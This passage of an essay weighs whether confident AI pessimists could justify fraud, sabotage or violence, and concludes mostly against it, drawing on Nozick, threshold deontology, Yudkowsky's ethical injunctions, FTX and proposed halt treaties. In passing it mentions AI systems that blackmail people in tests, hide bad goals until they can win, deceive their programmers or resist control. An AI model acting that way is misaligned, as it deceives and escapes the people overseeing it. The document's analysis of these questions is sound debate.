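Collman's point becomes more serious when many people gamble at once. One reader imagined a hundred people with no shared leadership, each following the slogan and often working at cross-purposes. If ten groups each try a scheme with the modest side effect of cutting humanity's remaining chance in the kinder world by a tenth, together they lower it from 50% to about 17%.

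One commenter argued that it is much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a slogan has to inspire many good plans for each dangerous one. Ladish called the concern legitimate but thought that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, which is weak reassurance because the cult did kill people. He was also frustrated that readers expected a warning at all, and wrote that someone who urges people to stand up to bullies should not have to tell them not to commit murder. But he conceded that "dignity" was the better word for discouraging unethical acts, and he believed that a shortage of good plans was a bigger problem than an excess of dangerous ones.

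### Above the break-even point

A pessimist can accept all of this and still be sure enough of doom that gambling raises the overall chance of survival. Yudkowsky's 99.5% estimate is an example. If the two worlds are as described above, that figure implies about 99.2% credence in the grim model. The kinder world still accounts for about 80% of his chance of survival, yet the gamble would raise his total from 0.5% to 2.1%. When the total is this small, a gamble can sacrifice most of the hope that lies where the model is wrong and still raise the total, provided it does enough good where the model is right.

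How much good the act does under the grim model therefore matters a great deal. The table varies that gain while keeping the damage in the kinder world fixed at a fall from 50% to 20%.

| Survival under the grim model after the gamble | Credence above which the gamble pays | Overall doom estimate at that credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| 0.5% | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| 2% | 94.0% | 96.9% |
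| 10% | 75.2% | 87.5% |

With Yudkowsky's figure, the gamble is worth taking if it raises the chance of survival under the grim model from 0.1% to at least about 0.34%. To refuse based on consequences alone, he has to believe that a drastic act would not achieve even that, and he might well believe it. When a commenter proposed several ways to gain a few years, including deliberately reversing progress in computer chips, and admitted that the odds were low, Yudkowsky asked whether the plan was to do the bad thing and then almost certainly die anyway.

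The gain from a desperate gamble may also be smaller than it looks. People choose the scheme that looks best to them, and the schemes that look best are disproportionately the ones whose benefits somebody has overestimated. Uncertainty alone would not make the estimated gain too high on average, but choosing this way does. This happens even to honest planners, and any bias in judging whether one's own case is a moral exception would add to it. A person who might be wrong about how AI will behave is also likely to be wrong about how governments will respond to sabotage.

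### Whether anyone can be that sure

With a 2% gain, a pessimist must be more than 94% confident in the grim model for the gamble to be worth taking. That means giving less than a 6% chance that the odds of survival are about even, which is roughly what Christiano estimated in 2026 for a world that builds AI as fast as possible.

Christiano's 2022 list is useful here because he takes the danger seriously. He agreed that AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, that this could happen abruptly, and that there may be no clear warning. In 2019 he thought humanity was as likely as not to rise to such a challenge, and COVID-19 made him less hopeful. But he thought Yudkowsky was "wildly overconfident" about several steps in the argument, and his reasons apply directly to the 94% figure.

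Christiano also questioned how anyone could know that alignment is so hard. Yudkowsky relies largely on his own experience working on it. Christiano replied that society had put very little effort into the problem, and that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. If so, MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from humans, is weak evidence that nobody can find one. Christiano also expected researchers to learn a lot from experiments on weaker systems, even though they have to get alignment right the first time it really matters.

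Christiano's point about politics may weaken the case for extreme confidence even more, because it does not depend on alignment. He agreed that persuading the world not to build powerful AI is a very difficult policy problem and that success would be historically unusual, but he thought success was much more likely than Yudkowsky's overall probability of survival. Anyone who gives a halt treaty even a 5% chance, and expects it to hold, cannot consistently put doom at 99.5%.

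Finally, Christiano questioned the record behind Yudkowsky's intuitions. He argued that if twenty years of thinking about AI had given Yudkowsky unusually good judgement, he should predict better than other people, and offered to compete with him on any questions Yudkowsky chose. He also named two past misses: Yudkowsky had bet against physicists on the existence of the Higgs boson, and had thought that real AI would more likely come from a small group than from a large industry. Two misses chosen by an opponent are a small sample, though the second is more relevant because it concerns AI development.

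In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue against the whole case for doom. They have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a company whose critics tell them its work will destroy the world. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers almost no evidence from real AI systems that training produces alien motives. The book's online supplement lists cases such as an AI that blackmailed people in a test and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are thoroughly human vices and are rare in today's chatbots.

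They also think AI training is more like upbringing than evolution. Natural selection can shape a brain only through the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly. Someone who grows up where everyone regards lending at interest as immoral will very predictably think so too. They also doubt that developers will have only one try. They expect AI systems to pass through a long stage in which the systems can resist control in some circumstances but cannot take over, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but could not conquer the world. Developers could find and fix problems during that stage.

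The point about human vices offers little comfort because, as a commenter noted, a single superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in, eight months after the essay appeared, is evidence against relaxed views of current training, but it is also the kind of visible failure that Barnett and colleagues expected.

Their charge that the theory is unfalsifiable matters most for how confident anyone can be in it. Another commenter defended the pessimists by pointing out, correctly, that some dangers would appear only in very capable systems, so a logical argument can be good without data. But if an AI with bad goals would behave well until it could win, we can't use the good behaviour of today's systems to tell the grim model from the kinder world. Confidence in the grim model must then rest mainly on the argument, and arguments with several steps rarely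 justify 99% confidence. If the grim model needs five independent steps, someone who is 94% sure of it must be 98.8% sure of each step on average. Yudkowsky's estimate implies 99.2% confidence in the model, which requires an average of more than 99.8% for each step.

Pessimists would say that survival, not doom, is the outcome that needs many things to go right. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares superintelligence with a space probe, which engineers cannot reach to repair after launch. Space probes succeed only sometimes, and only because their builders are extremely careful. The essay calls it crazy to think a cheerful, careless team has even a 10% chance of landing one. *Success without dignity* instead presumes that "luck could be enough" unless somebody shows otherwise, though it grants that many people will find its picture of success vague and wishful.

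Neither starting point settles the matter. The space probe is a good reason to expect trouble, and it might well take someone's estimate of survival below 10%. Getting from there to 0.5% takes further evidence about AI in particular, and that evidence is in dispute. A field's best minds may also be poor judges of what they will soon be able to do. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi, a famously good estimator, put nuclear energy fifty years away, if it was possible at all, about two years before he oversaw the building of the first reactor. The essay uses the story to criticise experts who make up sceptical numbers. But Fermi misjudged the difficulty of a technical problem in his own field, and a pessimist who thinks alignment is out of reach could be making the same mistake. One anecdote cannot show how often that happens, but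 a rate of about one in sixteen would be enough to matter.

Informed people have also continued to disagree. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, written for LessWrong's review of 2022, describes the two men as representing opposite camps in a continuing debate. A commenter on Christiano's list of disagreements claimed that most people working on alignment held views closer to Christiano's than to Yudkowsky's. This disagreement doesn't prove Yudkowsky wrong, and he would say that he has seen the counterarguments and found them weak. But it is hard to see how he could justify putting the chance that those arguments are right below one in a hundred.

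Most people who hold very high doom estimates have not worked through the arguments as Yudkowsky has. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* was written out of concern that the dignity post was wrong and potentially very damaging. It attributes the post's influence to people's tendency to defer to Yudkowsky, since the post contained few substantial arguments. People who defer to him still have to allow for the possibility that he is mistaken. Someone who gives 90% weight to his view, and 10% to an even chance of survival, has about 89% credence in the grim model. That is below the break-even point, so they should refuse the gamble, even though the same arithmetic would let Yudkowsky take it.

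## Moral rules that hold when everything is at stake

Someone as sure of doom as Yudkowsky can accept that a desperate gamble would raise humanity's chance of survival and still refuse it because they think the act is wrong. They reject the last premise in the argument for gambling, that no moral rule forbids the act. This is the only reason for restraint that would still hold if the gambler were right about AI and about the scheme working. Critics can object that anyone who lets 8 billion people die to keep a rule must care more about the rule than about the people.

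### Limits on what one may do

The American philosopher Robert Nozick called such rules side constraints in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), meaning that they limit what one may do in pursuit of any goal, however good. He contrasted this with treating fewer violations of the rule as a goal. Suppose a mob will kill and burn its way through a neighbourhood unless somebody punishes a man for a crime he did not commit. A person who wants as few violations of rights as possible would punish him, since one violation prevents many, but a person who accepts a side constraint would refuse, because the rule covers their own conduct, whatever the mob does next.

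The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives a simpler version. W is about to kill X, Y and Z, and A can stop W only by killing B. On Nozick's view, A must not kill B, even if one death is in some sense less bad than three.

His reason was that people are separate from one another. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, which makes sense because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. When a crowd sacrifices one man for the good of society, he loses and other people benefit. No larger being experiences both the loss and the gain. Nozick concluded that the benefit to others gives them no right to use him.

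Extinction is a hard case for this argument, because the victims of a desperate gamble would also die if nobody stopped the AI. If a fraud raised everyone's chance of survival by two percentage points, the investors who lost their savings would benefit too, and some might think the trade worthwhile. Nozick even allowed, in a chapter on risk, that people may sometimes cross the boundary of another person's rights without consent if they pay due compensation. But here the victims are compensated only if the swindler's estimate is right, and nobody can compensate a person they have killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this chapter fits badly with the rest of the book, where Nozick wrote that even a system of compensated violations "embodies the use of persons as means".

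A gambler could also reply that people who are building a lethal AI are not innocent bystanders. Nozick's constraint forbids aggression but allows defensive force against a threat, and he thought this might include an innocent threat, such as someone who has been thrown down a well on top of you. However, he also held that if an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain fact were true, nobody may do it without establishing that fact from the best position feasible. Here the gambler would have to establish that these particular people are about to kill everyone, and people who have studied the matter for years disagree about that. A government that can summon experts and company records is better placed to settle the question than one person acting alone, which may be part of why some pessimists accept force from states but not from individuals.

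### Whether the rules give way to catastrophe

Nozick did not say whether side constraints hold in the worst cases. In a footnote, he asks whether they are absolute or whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", a question he says he hopes "largely to avoid". Boaheng and Cooper, in *Robert Nozick, Libertarian?*, interpret the footnote as acknowledging that people may violate rights in such circumstances, but its wording does not commit Nozick to that view.

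*Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that Nozick's discussion slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons may well show that a society cannot treat its members as spare parts, but it takes a further argument to show that no number of other lives could ever matter more. Someone who defends a gamble as a way to save 8 billion lives needs only the weaker claim to be true.

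Deontology is the family of moral theories that hold some acts to be wrong even when they have the best results. Consequentialism, its opposite, judges acts only by their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007, substantially revised 2024) describes an absolutist version of deontology in which moral rules hold whatever the consequences. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", and AI pessimists are among the few people who expect the world to perish.

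Threshold deontology is the view that moral rules bind until the harm from following them passes some very high level. For example, someone may not torture an innocent person to save two others, but may do so to save a thousand if the threshold lies between those numbers. Some threshold deontologists set the same threshold for every rule, while others set a higher one for more serious wrongs, so that it takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby.

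Extinction seems to pass any threshold a person could name. But in the standard examples, breaking the rule is certain to work, as when torture is sure to reveal a hidden bomb. A desperate gamble has only a small chance of success, so the threshold deontologist has to decide how to count that chance.

If what matters is the average number of lives saved, anyone who thinks an act adds one chance in 8 million to humanity's survival can count it as saving a thousand lives, and on the example above may torture for it. Such a rule restrains nobody who thinks extinction is likely. If the act must instead be likely to prevent the catastrophe, a gamble that raises the chance of survival from 1% to 3% does not qualify, because everyone still dies 97 times in 100. This requirement forbids some acts with excellent average results, but a threshold deontologist has good reason to accept that, because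 otherwise the view turns into consequentialism whenever extinction is a possibility.

It is hard to justify any particular number of lives as the threshold for breaking a moral rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why the threshold should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred or two thousand. If the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, it would apparently be permissible to put another person in danger and then kill an innocent person to save them all. Pessimists face a similar problem. If a movement excuses violence above some estimate of the probability of doom, its angriest members have a reason to raise their estimates.

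Defenders of desperate gambles also say that most of the harm they cause would fall on a world that was about to end. Some deontologists distinguish causing a death from hastening one that is about to happen. If a falling climber is dragging a rescuer down too, the rescuer may cut the rope. But the climber's death is plainly seconds away, while death from superintelligence is a prediction about the coming years. Since everyone dies eventually, "about to happen" has to be defined quite strictly, or the distinction would excuse any murder.

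Deontologists can more easily reject the claim that near-certain doom makes drastic action a duty. Many of them hold that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. A person who declines to commit a crime has not killed anyone, whereas the companies that build the AI would have. This permits a pessimist to refuse, though it may not console them much.

In *War and Massacre*, Nagel defended absolute rules partly because in practice they are often "the only barrier before the abyss of utilitarian apologetics for large-scale murder". His absolutism allows violence in a clearly just cause but limits what kind is used and against whom. This practical argument is about what people do once they start looking for an exception, rather than whether a true one could exist.

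### Minds that find reasons

Yudkowsky wrote about this long before he announced that MIRI would die with dignity. His October 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* begins with an evolutionary account of why power corrupts, which the Alignment Forum's *ethical injunction* summarises. Abusing power helped our ancestors to reproduce, but people who looked likely to abuse it struggled to get it. The best way to hide the intention was not to have it, so evolution favoured people who sincerely believed that they would rule well but took advantage once they were in charge.

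If that is right, the feeling that one ought to seize power for everyone's good is weak evidence that one should, since people would have the feeling either way. A person also cannot detect the bias by introspection, because a distorted judgement feels like an accurate one. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware".

His remedy is a rule against the act itself, such as "do not murder even for the good of the tribe". He considered a softer rule against acts that merely *seem* to help the tribe, but people would then answer that theirs really would help.

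Yudkowsky tried the rule on the puzzle in which pushing one innocent person in front of a train is certain to save five. A human could reply that the puzzle requires a certainty no human can have, and that perhaps an incorruptible mind ought to push. Yudkowsky wrote out this reply but then called it a dodge, because real life can force such choices on people. Legal systems, for example, already accept that jailing the guilty means jailing some number of innocent people, though nobody writes the number down.

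*Ethical Injunctions* (2008), which he published six days later, illustrates the same idea with an AI whose programmers have not finished giving it goals. If the AI concludes that it should deceive them, the most likely explanation is that something has gone wrong with its goals. A sensible design would therefore have it shut down automatically whenever it reaches that conclusion, without first reconsidering whether shutting down is a good idea. The faulty goals would also affect that judgment.

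An ethical injunction, for a person, is a rule against doing something even when it seems right. Yudkowsky's example is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, because "it's far more likely that you've made a mistake". He justified such rules partly by "corrupted hardware", his term for the way evolved human brains can make self-serving acts seem right. He also argued that some acts are "black swan bets", which go well several times and then, for reasons the planner never considered, fail badly enough to wipe out all the earlier gains.

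Self-deception was his main example of a black swan bet. Some people have surely been better off with a false belief, just as some lottery tickets win, but nobody can tell in advance which false beliefs will help. He also said that people had urged him to lie about advanced AI to win support, but never mentioned that each lie has to be defended against every truth that could expose it.

The argument from corrupted hardware is strongest when the gambler stands to gain. A company that wants to save the world by being the first to control a superintelligence is in exactly the position Yudkowsky described, and so is a swindler who holds the money. The argument is weaker against a lone attacker who expects to spend decades in prison, though that person may still want to be a hero. The black swan argument matters more for such a person.

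The evidence for the bias is also weaker than Yudkowsky's confident tone suggests. His evolutionary explanation is plausible, but he mentions "historical statistics" about where such reasoning leads without giving any.

### How often a felt exception is right

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what the argument needs. Suppose that one situation in 1,000 truly calls for breaking a serious moral rule. A careful reasoner recognises 90% of these situations and wrongly sees an exception in only 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 situations, 100 call for breaking the rule, and the reasoner spots 90 of them. The reasoner also sees an exception in 999 of the other 99,900. So the chance that a felt exception is real is

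(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.083

or about 8%. This reasoner judges 99% of all situations correctly, and is still wrong about eleven times out of twelve when an exception seems due. In log-odds, the feeling adds 6.5 bits to a starting point of −10, which is strong evidence that does not go far enough.

The figures are invented, and the answer changes a lot with them. The table keeps the 90% and varies the other two.

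| True exceptions | 0.1% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 48% | 8% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

Fear and anger probably push people towards breaking moral rules. A gambler would expect justified exceptions to those rules to be common when the world is about to end, but if the pessimists are right about AI, they should be rarer than usual, because hardly anything would work. Doom raises the value of an act that works without making any given crime more likely to work.

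The gambler's better reply is that an 8% chance of being right may be enough. Acting on all 1,089 cases that feel like exceptions would bring 90 gains and 999 losses, which is worthwhile if the average gain is more than about eleven times the average loss. Someone who robs a bank for charity is unlikely to do eleven times as much good when right as harm when wrong, so the rule against robbery still holds. But a person who believes that one crime could save 160 million lives on average can accept the calculation, divide by twelve, and still weigh 13 million lives against a handful.

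Yudkowsky's argument therefore works against extinction-sized stakes only if mistaken exceptions also do large-scale damage, though each can do much less harm than a correct exception would do good. If a correct gamble would add two percentage points to humanity's chance of survival, a mistaken one has to take away only about 0.18 of a point, for instance by discrediting people whose warnings governments might have listened to. If the harm is limited to a few victims, the expected benefit of gambling outweighs it, and only something like Nozick's side constraint protects them.

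### Taking the errors into account

Someone who knows about corrupted hardware and black swan bets could argue for including them in the calculation and robbing the bank if that still comes out best. Yudkowsky's main answer was that the bias can affect the correction too. He added that people who think they are cleverer than their ethics always seem to argue for looser rules, while someone honestly correcting errors should sometimes find that a rule was too lax. He said he had made his own rules much stricter than the ones he grew up with.

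This is a good test for pessimists. Someone who comes to believe that AI will kill everyone might reasonably become more careful about the truth, because so much now depends on other people believing the warnings. If they only ever use the belief to justify things they would once have ruled out, they should suspect it.

One reader of the dignity post objected that they would break moral rules for one extra chance in 100,000. The exchange began with a call for "no holds barred memetic warfare", meaning propaganda on a scale that would make countries cooperate to stop AI. When another commenter asked whether this was clearly a less dignified way to die, the reader replied that dignity exists only in human minds and that "Nature grades us upon what happens, not how hard we try." The reader also complained that Yudkowsky had assumed that no unethical strategy works.

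A third person replied that the post makes a narrower claim and restated the 2008 argument, that thinking one has found a loophole is a sign of having misjudged the odds. Yudkowsky, answering a related proposal in the same discussion, wrote that people who give up their ethics on the assumption that they "must be buying something positive" only harm the worlds that survive.

The reader was right that effort alone does not improve the outcome, and Yudkowsky's definition of dignity as a gain in log-odds already accounts for this. They disagree about what a sacrifice proves. Giving up one's principles is painful, and people can easily feel that anything so painful must achieve something, but the pain is no evidence that it does. With the 8% figure, a claimed gain of one in 100,000 disappears if a mistaken violation lowers humanity's chance of survival by about one in 1.1 million. Nobody can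 show that a propaganda campaign would do less harm than that.

### Maximisation and the fall of FTX

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible, and it has supplied much of the money and many of the people in AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest funders, warned the movement about this aim in his September 2022 essay *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. He argued that maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are really sure you have picked the right thing. He wrote that effective altruists are trying to maximise something they cannot define or measure and disagree about.

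Karnofsky used honesty as one example. Many effective altruists lean towards utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that aims at the greatest total wellbeing, and it is unclear whether utilitarianism tells people to keep promises when breaking them would help. Karnofsky expected that even if 80% of the movement's utilitarians thought it did, the other 20% would make the community unusually dishonest. He thought most members behaved well because they were moderate people with ordinary scruples, and that the movement's ideas gave them too little guidance. One reader objected that the stronger pressure on the movement was towards moderation.

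In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was effective altruism's best-known donor, and his foundation had paid for AI safety work. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm and pleaded guilty, testified that he did not think utilitarianism could justify rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal", and that he thought the only rule that mattered was to do whatever would maximise utility.

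Both of Yudkowsky's grounds for ethical injunctions apply to Bankman-Fried, who had an unselfish reason for acts that made him rich and famous, and whose bets paid off until they failed all at once. In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky had mentioned that he did not steal from banks to fund his altruistic projects. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic alignment researcher, linked to that post on 10 November 2022, as FTX was failing, when he argued that fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable.

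FTX is limited evidence of how often such reasoning goes wrong, because it is a single case that drew attention by ending so badly. People who cheated for a good cause and got away with it do not appear in the record. Many financiers have also committed fraud without a philosophical motive, so nobody can say how much of this fraud came from utilitarian reasoning and how much from ordinary greed. Yudkowsky's theory predicts that even Bankman-Fried would have found the two hard to tell apart.

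The experience of careful people near FTX may be more telling. Karnofsky later wrote that before the collapse he had been starting to trust his own intuitions more and to be less cautious, partly because people associated with FTX seemed to be succeeding that way. He had published a warning about maximisation during this period. After the collapse, he said that he would keep most of the essay but make its reassuring part much less reassuring, and that he had raised his estimate of how much harm a few bad actors can do.

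### People of sound judgement

Yudkowsky called "the end does not justify the means" just "consequentialist reasoning at one meta-level up", a way to correct for human bias. He wrote that he would not recommend the rule to a society of AIs that made well-calibrated estimates. He also imagined creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimate the harm that their self-serving acts do to others. They would need a rule that the ends do not *prohibit* the means, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. One commenter pointed out that philosophers such as R. M. Hare had already discussed the idea in terms of angels, who can calculate perfectly and so need no simple rules. Another asked why a rule that corrects for human bias should match the conventions of one's own society.

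On this account, a person with excellent judgement has no reason of their own to obey the rule. Suppose someone recognised 90% of true exceptions and wrongly saw an exception in only one ordinary case in 10,000. Even if true exceptions were as rare as one case in 1,000, that person would be right about 90% of the time when they judged a case to be an exception. But it is hard to know that one has such judgement. If one person in twenty has it and knows it, and three in ten of the others wrongly believe they have it, only about 15% of those who trust their own judgement are right to do so. A track record would help, but nobody lives through enough moral emergencies to check an error rate of one in 10,000.

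Sound judgement also offers less protection when many people face the same choice. If a hundred people consider the same crime, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly thinking it justified, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them goes ahead. Someone with sound judgement might want everyone to keep a rule that they personally could safely do without. If they break it openly, others with worse judgement will follow.

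LessWrong's *ethical injunction* has an argument that applies more directly to such a person. A man planning a murder confesses to a priest only because he expects the priest not to testify. The priest could apparently save a life by breaking the seal of confession, but he has that chance only because people trust priests to keep it. If priests made exceptions for murder, murderers would not confess.

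Many pessimists are in the priest's position. AI companies let some of them test systems before release, and officials listen to others because they seem to be telling the truth. If pessimists were known to lie or sabotage whenever the stakes were high enough, companies and officials would keep them out, however good their judgement was, since pessimists say the stakes are always that high. This argument has little force for someone nobody has trusted with anything, but Nozick's side constraint still applies to them, because a victim's rights do not depend on how well the attacker reasons.

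Yudkowsky was unsure that he could endorse rules that hold without exception, "over all possible epistemic states", and he gave a wartime case that he could not condemn. In 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water, a material for nuclear research, to Germany, and eighteen people died. A watchman had found the saboteurs on board and let them stay because they told him they were hiding from the Gestapo. Their leader, Knut Haukelid, considered warning him, decided that it might endanger the mission, and shook his hand.

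The case comes close to breaking Yudkowsky's own rule about innocent people who have helped you, yet he wrote that he couldn't say a word against it. He also thought Germany very likely would not have built a bomb anyway, so the sabotage, his best example of a true exception, may have been unnecessary. But Haukelid was serving the Allies in a war, not acting on a private theory about what the enemy might do. He also had good reason to expect the sabotage to work, because Germany's heavy water came from a single captured plant and the shipment was on one boat.

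## The argument that unlawful force would not stop AI

Yudkowsky argues that no private crime could stop AI development, because it has no single target like the boat the Norwegian saboteurs had to sink. He made the case in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay he published in April 2026 after an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The essay rejects the premise that a desperate act would raise the odds of survival. Yudkowsky needs to reject it more than most pessimists do, because someone who puts the chance of doom at 99.5% could justify a gamble for a gain of a fraction of a percentage point.

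### Why one company or one country is not enough

Yudkowsky starts with whom a product can harm. If it endangers only customers who understand the risk, he would leave the matter to them and the seller. Cigarette smoke harms people nearby, so cities and countries can try different laws and people can decide where to live. A superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet from whoever built it, so moving would not protect them. When politicians asked him about their proposed national ban on new data centres, he told them that a superintelligence in a data centre abroad could kill them just as easily. They later added a rule against exporting AI chips to countries without similar laws.

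Yudkowsky then argues that nobody in the industry is indispensable. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. If Google's founders ended all its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed, because Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, already has more orders than it can fill. If a researcher died by accident before making the next advance, somebody else would make a different one a few months later. AI researchers often give this as a reason for staying in their jobs, and Yudkowsky thinks they are right about the facts, whether or not it is an excuse.

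In many other causes, partial success helps. Campaigners who stop one coal-fired power station leave a little less carbon dioxide in the air. But Yudkowsky says that if somebody shut down 5% of AI research, everyone would still die, slightly later. Suppose superintelligence is three years away and research speed is proportional to the number of researchers. Losing 5% of them would delay it by about two months. Yudkowsky expects a shorter delay, because adding researchers speeds up the work less than proportionally. If speed were proportional to the square root of their number, the delay would be about four weeks.

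### Desperation does not make an act work

Yudkowsky asks how certain a parent must be that their child has terminal cancer before they start killing puppies. Killing puppies does not cure cancer, so it makes no more sense at 99.9% certainty than at 10%. This argument is unusual among the pessimists' reasons for restraint because it does not weaken as the estimate of doom rises, as doubts about that estimate do. He also says he gets blank stares when he asks his opponents whether they would conclude that superintelligence was never going to happen if they read that police had arrested him for attacking an AI company's headquarters.

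One reader thought the comparison unfair to the people who most need to hear it, because someone who attacks an AI executive thinks the executive is helping to cause the disaster and does not pick a victim at random. The reader suggested a parent who kills smokers instead. That example is better, and it slightly weakens Yudkowsky's argument. Killing smokers would still not save the child, but smoking does cause cancer, so the parent's theory about causes would no longer be absurd. Another reader pointed out that "violence does not help at all" and "violence helps less than the alternatives" are different claims, and that Yudkowsky relies on the first. The second is easier to defend, and a pessimist only has to think that a gamble does more harm than good to refuse it.

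### Force that people can avoid

Yudkowsky thinks that stopping AI would require some force. His essay opens with a joke by the writer P. J. O'Rourke, that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. As a boy, Yudkowsky concluded from the joke that government is violence. He now thinks the form of the violence matters a great deal. In a well-run state, people know that nobody will shoot them if they pay their taxes. The threat comes from a few sources, such as the country and the city, whose rules an ordinary person can learn. The rules may still be terrible, but a peasant unjustly forced to hand over two thirds of the harvest can at least avoid the soldiers by complying. Private attackers publish no rules, and nobody can make a complete list of such attackers.

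The law he wants is a halt treaty, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft. The United States and China would sign first. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored site. The treaty would also forbid training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. By 2025, about 30 models had already been trained with more than ten times that many.

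The treaty also has to keep working. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the full proposal by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. A limit that is safe today would therefore have to drop by about two thirds next year to stay as safe, unless the treaty also restrained research. Governments can keep adjusting a limit for decades, which no single act of sabotage could do. The team thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. Governments could monitor a group of that size, but losing one member would not make a meaningful difference to the research.

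Yudkowsky's model for a ban on superintelligence is nuclear non-proliferation. In 1945 people feared that if every country got nuclear weapons, somebody would eventually use them. Nobody thought they had to attack the owners of uranium mines to prove they believed this, because such attacks would not have changed the reasons countries wanted the bomb. Instead, people built a coalition and then a system of treaties and inspections, in which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite hating each other. Some people had thought that only a world dictatorship could prevent proliferation, and Yudkowsky cites their mistake in reply to critics who think such a ban would need a global tyranny.

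The comparison with nuclear weapons shows that rival powers can hold back a dangerous technology without a world government, but it is weaker evidence that they can hold it back completely. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The world has survived those failures, but Yudkowsky holds that a ban on superintelligence has to work everywhere, so a regime that only matched the nuclear one would not be enough. One of his readers added that AI, unlike warheads, makes money, which gives companies a strong reason to evade the rules. MIRI accepts that software is harder to control than nuclear weapons and proposes to control the hardware instead. Most AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, which makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Governments can use this bottleneck to enforce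 a ban by keeping inspectors in the factories.

Another reader noted that states have usually acted on dangerous technology only after it frightened them. The first treaty to limit nuclear tests came in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Pessimists who expect no warning from a superintelligence cannot count on a similar scare to make states act.

### The airstrike sentence

Yudkowsky had presented the policy to a wide audience three years earlier, in an article for TIME on 29 March 2023. An open letter had just asked AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. He declined to sign because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote that making a superintelligence safe enough not to kill everyone could easily take thirty years. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments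 or armies, and tracking of every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he argued, the allies should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

People mainly remembered the airstrike from Yudkowsky's proposal, and many remembered it wrongly. Pirate Wires' *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* described the proposal as airstrikes on any country that tried to build new clusters. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* treated the line about nuclear risk as the main point, and argued that if China bombed a data centre in San Antonio, the United States would respond with its full military force. Futurism quoted the airstrike sentence correctly but introduced it with "by any means necessary", a phrase Yudkowsky had not used.

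He replied within two days in addenda to the article. In one, he wrote that all law ultimately rests on force, that honest writers admit this, and that people who called his proposal "violence" were punishing him for being frank. In another, he explained that the nuclear risk he meant was retaliation by the country whose data centre the allies had destroyed. The allies would use conventional weapons, and he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

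His 2026 defence is angrier. By then, critics had spent three years quoting him as calling for "bombing datacenters", two words he says he never uttered. When he objected, they answered that there was no important difference. He replied that the difference must be important if people were willing to lie about it. He had meant state action to protect a ban that was already working, not a man attacking one data centre in his own country while all the others kept running.

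He is right about the sentence, but the nuclear misquotation had a little more basis than he allows. A reader of the 2026 essay found a transcript of a podcast from shortly before the TIME article, in which Yudkowsky wondered aloud how the world might reach a treaty under which America and China would both use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster. Yudkowsky had withdrawn the remark soon afterwards, and the reader corrected the comment to say so.

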